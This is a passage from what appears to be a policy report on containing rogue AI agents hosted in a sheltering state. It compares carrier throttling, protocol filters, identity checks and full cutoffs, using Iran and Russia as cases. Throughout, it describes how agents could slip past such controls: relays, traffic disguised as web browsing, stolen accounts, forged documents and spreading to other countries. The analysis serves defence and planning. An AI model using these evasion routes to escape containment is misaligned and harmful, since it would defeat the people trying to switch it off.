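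The exercise shows what experienced people might ask for in a crisis, but it didn't test whether those measures would work. The players were also mostly thinking about systems in their own country. Their interest in a back channel to China suggests a practical problem with restricting traffic at a refuge state's border, because rival powers whose carriers also serve that state would need to cooperate.

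### Which methods outsiders could copy

Outsiders could copy some of the restrictions Iran and Russia have placed on international links, but not the ones those governments apply close to users. This table's judgements are based on where each method acts, and nobody has tested most of them from outside the country.

| Method | Could outsiders copy it? |
|---|---|
| Iran's full cutoff at the gateway | Only if practically every foreign carrier took part |
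| Iran's slowing of all foreign traffic | Yes, on the links of carriers that take part |
| Iran's protocol filter | Yes, on the same links |
| Iran's allowlist | By address, but the state would still decide who uses each address |
| Russia's slowing of single services | Yes, if the service itself slows or refuses users from the country |
| Russia's 16 kB cap on foreign hosting companies | Yes, if the hosting companies apply it themselves |
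| Russia's allowlist for mobile phones | No, because mobile operators inside the country apply it |

The allowlist would be particularly weak if imposed from outside the country. If foreign carriers let through only the addresses of hospitals and banks, the state could move one of those addresses to a data centre running AI agents, and the carriers might not notice.

### Carriers that slow traffic at the border

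A foreign carrier could slow a country's traffic without reading any of it by setting a speed limit on the equipment that connects its network to the country's networks. That equipment may be in a third country. No carrier seems to have done this to a whole country, but in 2022 some stopped serving Russian customers altogether.

*Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (Madory, 2022) describes how Cogent, one of the world's largest carriers, gave its Russian customers a day's notice of disconnection after the invasion of Ukraine. Two of them, VEON and Transtelecom, lost their connections minutes after the deadline on 4 March. The state carrier Rostelecom and the mobile operator Megafon were still using Cogent three days later. Rostelecom also had at least four other foreign carriers.

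One of these was Lumen, the largest foreign carrier serving Russia. The security news site Krebs on Security reported on 8 March that Lumen would stop routing traffic for Russian organisations. Yet two days later, ThousandEyes' *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022) found no sign that Russia's main foreign links were constrained. Cogent and Lumen were still exchanging traffic with Russian providers, with Cogent doing so in cities such as Frankfurt and Stockholm.

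According to CircleID's *How is Russia connected to the wider Internet* (2022), Cogent lost eight direct links to Russian networks between 1 February and 19 March and gained none, while Lumen lost seven and gained two. CircleID noted that carriers usually sign yearly contracts, so more losses might follow. But later that year, *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022) found no major damage to Russia's network and attributed this to the many alternative carriers.

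The 2022 withdrawals are only weak evidence of what a coordinated restriction would do, because the companies acted separately, often slowly, and for commercial and legal reasons as well as political ones. Governments could order all the carriers under their control to act on the same day. But a network stays reachable unless every carrier that could pass on its traffic refuses to do so, as Campbell and Gahnberg (2022) explain in *Internet Impact Brief*. Losing only some of those carriers causes longer delays and reduces capacity.

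A simple calculation shows how much the remaining carriers matter. If carriers with a share *s* of the country's foreign capacity cut their links to a fraction *f* of normal speed, the share of capacity left is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *f*

If 90% of capacity is under restriction and those links are cut to 1% of normal, the country keeps 10.9% of its normal capacity. Cutting the same links off completely would only lower this to 10%. Persuading the remaining carriers to join would therefore be more useful than tightening the limit. Those carriers could also sell the country more capacity, which the formula leaves out.

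Persuading neighbours may be difficult. Even in the first months of the war, the number of Ukrainian networks with direct links to Russian ones fell only from 30 to 19, according to *Impact of the First Months of War on Routing and Latency* (2022). Restrictions also affect countries that depend on the target's networks. Madory found that Cogent's withdrawal affected Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which get some of their foreign connections through VEON and Transtelecom.

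A carrier can't tell whether a large encrypted download is a film, a company's backup or model weights from the visible labels and the size and timing of packets. i2Coalition's *DNS at Risk* (2025) argues that internet routing was not designed to judge content. The group represents infrastructure companies that don't want to police traffic, but its technical point is sound, since a carrier generally can't tell an agent from an ordinary user.

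Carriers outside the country could still slow traffic to and from known data centres and leave homes alone, because public registers list which organisations hold which blocks of addresses. This would target the places most likely to have hardware for large models, places that Iran's slowdowns partly spared. It would also hurt every other customer of those data centres, and agents could send their traffic over the domestic network and out through home connections.

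Carriers could also slow an address only after it has received a certain amount of data each day. With a limit of 10 GB, an address would need 100 days to receive a 1 TB model, but less than two days for a 16 GB one. Ordinary browsing would mostly stay below the limit, except where many mobile users share an address. But agents with ten addresses would need only ten days for the large model. Carriers would also have to share their counts, or agents could use a separate allowance with each one. This scheme is an inference and would need testing on real traffic.

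### Networks that drop some protocols

Foreign networks could also drop particular kinds of traffic to and from the country, such as SSH or connections to Bitcoin nodes. These simple filters don't require decryption, but agents could avoid them by using ordinary web traffic, as they could with Iran's filters.

Telling real web traffic from disguised traffic would take deep packet inspection. This would be harder for a foreign carrier than for Russia's inspection boxes, which sit near users, because data often leaves a country through one carrier and returns through another. Each carrier might then see only half of a connection. A third country friendly to the target could also hide the traffic's origin by carrying it through an encrypted tunnel. The traffic would then appear to come from the third country, so networks further away would have to filter that country's traffic too.

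Protocol filters could also harm the people outsiders least want to harm. Residents of a repressive state may rely on VPNs to read foreign news, and a filter that dropped VPN traffic would make the state's own censorship more effective. Agents could set up a replacement connection more easily than most residents. There is little reason to choose this measure unless there is a specific protocol that agents can't do without.

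### Companies that refuse customers

Cloud providers, payment companies and the operators of model-hosting sites can see much more than a carrier can, because encrypted connections end at their servers. A model provider can read the requests it receives. A cloud provider knows who pays for a machine and how heavily they use it, and a site operator knows which files a visitor downloads.

The simplest restriction is to refuse connections from the country's addresses. In March 2022, ThousandEyes found that a large Russian bank's website was refusing connections from most places outside Russia, probably to protect against attacks. ThousandEyes described this kind of rule as fairly trivial to set up. A foreign company could refuse connections from a refuge state in the same way, but this would block residents as well as agents.

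Relays in third countries are a serious weakness of address rules, because the company sees the relay's address, which may look like an ordinary home connection. Krebs on Security reported in 2025 that proxy and anonymity services at some of the largest American internet providers had acquired large blocks of Ukrainian addresses. The place where an address was once registered may therefore be a poor guide to where its user is now.

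Identity checks don't have this problem because they apply to the customer. A cloud provider could require a verified person or business behind each account, and a payment company could refuse to transfer money until it had the same information. An agent could not pass these checks just by using relays. It could still steal an account, forge documents or find a person to help. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the strongest models were already best at obtaining money and computing power.

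Companies can also check for automation. ThousandEyes found a Russian mining company whose website blocked visitors until they proved in their browser that they were human. An agent that can operate a browser might pass such a check, and many legitimate programs would fail it. A model's provider has a better chance of recognising rogue agents because it can read their requests, but requests to write code or manage a server often look the same whoever sends them.

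Hosting companies can also cut off machines that customers have already rented. When Cogent ended its contracts with Russian customers, it switched off the equipment they kept in its data centres and blocked their access to rented servers. A similar order could cut an agent off from the servers it uses abroad within a day, if the provider knew which customers to disconnect.

Model-hosting sites have less power over agents. They can refuse to send a newly released model to the refuge state, but anyone in a third country can download the file and pass it on.

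### The case for partial measures

Partial measures would usually do less harm to residents than a full cutoff. Campbell and Gahnberg stress that people living through wars or under oppressive governments depend on the internet for reliable information and to stay safe. Their point is a good argument for closing suspicious accounts or limiting particular data centres, but a much weaker one for a severe national speed limit, which would make websites unusable for residents while still letting agents exchange text.

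Even refusals by individual companies can cause unexpected damage. Campbell and Gahnberg give the example of an important service that depends on a foreign cloud system to check users' logins. If the cloud company refused to serve the whole country, the service would stop working even though its own servers were fine. Governments could reduce this risk by exempting hospitals and other essential services, but each exemption might give agents a way around the restrictions.

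Less harmful measures should also be easier to keep up. Iran's second cutoff did great harm and lasted 87 days, whereas Russia has made allowlists a routine part of its mobile internet. But both governments controlled the networks. A coalition of outsiders would have to stop its own carriers from abandoning the restrictions, while carriers elsewhere could profit by taking their customers. Campbell and Gahnberg also warn that networks might not undo political restrictions after a conflict ends, and that such restrictions could encourage censorship elsewhere. A fixed expiry date might help, but nobody has tested one on this kind of restriction.

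Outsiders could also tighten partial measures in steps, giving the state a reason to cooperate at each stage. They might begin with identity checks, then slow traffic to and from suspected data centres, and threaten a full cutoff if the state still refused to act. Starting gently would also limit the damage if the outsiders had blamed the wrong country, which is a concern because the RAND players' choices depended so much on knowing who was behind the attack.

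The drawback is that each step gives agents warning of the next. They could use the time to download models and rent servers in other countries, much as Iranians moved Bitcoin off exchanges before the shutdown of January 2026. Outsiders could keep later steps secret, but that would put less pressure on the state than a public threat.

### The case against partial measures

The main technical objection is that agents need very little data, especially if they run on models already inside the country. This is a strong objection to using speed limits to stop coordination, but it matters less when outsiders want to delay the transfer of a newly stolen model, disrupt joint training across the border or cut agents off from a model abroad. Refusing an agent an account works however little data the agent sends.

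The state might also help the agents get around the restrictions by giving them government connections, assigning them new addresses or buying capacity through a friendly neighbouring country. Iran's exempt users show that a few good connections can carry a lot of traffic when most people have none. A full cutoff would leave fewer such routes, but a determined state could still use satellites, couriers or links that outsiders had missed.

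A state that only refuses to shut agents down may not go that far. Its carriers might comply with foreign limits to keep their international business, and its banks might close accounts to avoid sanctions. The effect of restrictions therefore depends largely on whether the state is protecting the agents or only tolerating them. But a restriction severe enough to damage the whole economy would give even a tolerant government good reason to build ways around it, and agents could use these too. This is a guess about how governments would behave, since neither Iran nor Russia was responding to outsiders trying to contain AI.

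The most worrying objection is that partial measures waste time, because agents could spread to other countries while governments waited to see whether a mild restriction worked. In the test by Air and colleagues, a small model moved through machines in four countries in under three hours, though the targets were deliberately weak. If real agents could spread nearly that fast, tightening restrictions every few weeks would be far too slow.

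A full cutoff could also take time, because nearly every carrier would have to agree to it. A model provider can close accounts the same day, without waiting for a neighbouring state or a rival power. Partial measures could therefore begin while governments negotiated a cutoff. Vermeer recommends planning and coordination before a crisis, which would make more options available than the few one country can carry out alone. Plans for a refuge state could specify which carriers would act, which services would stay open, and what evidence would trigger a full cutoff. Restrictions would only provide time, which people would have to use to find the agents and get the machines running them switched off.
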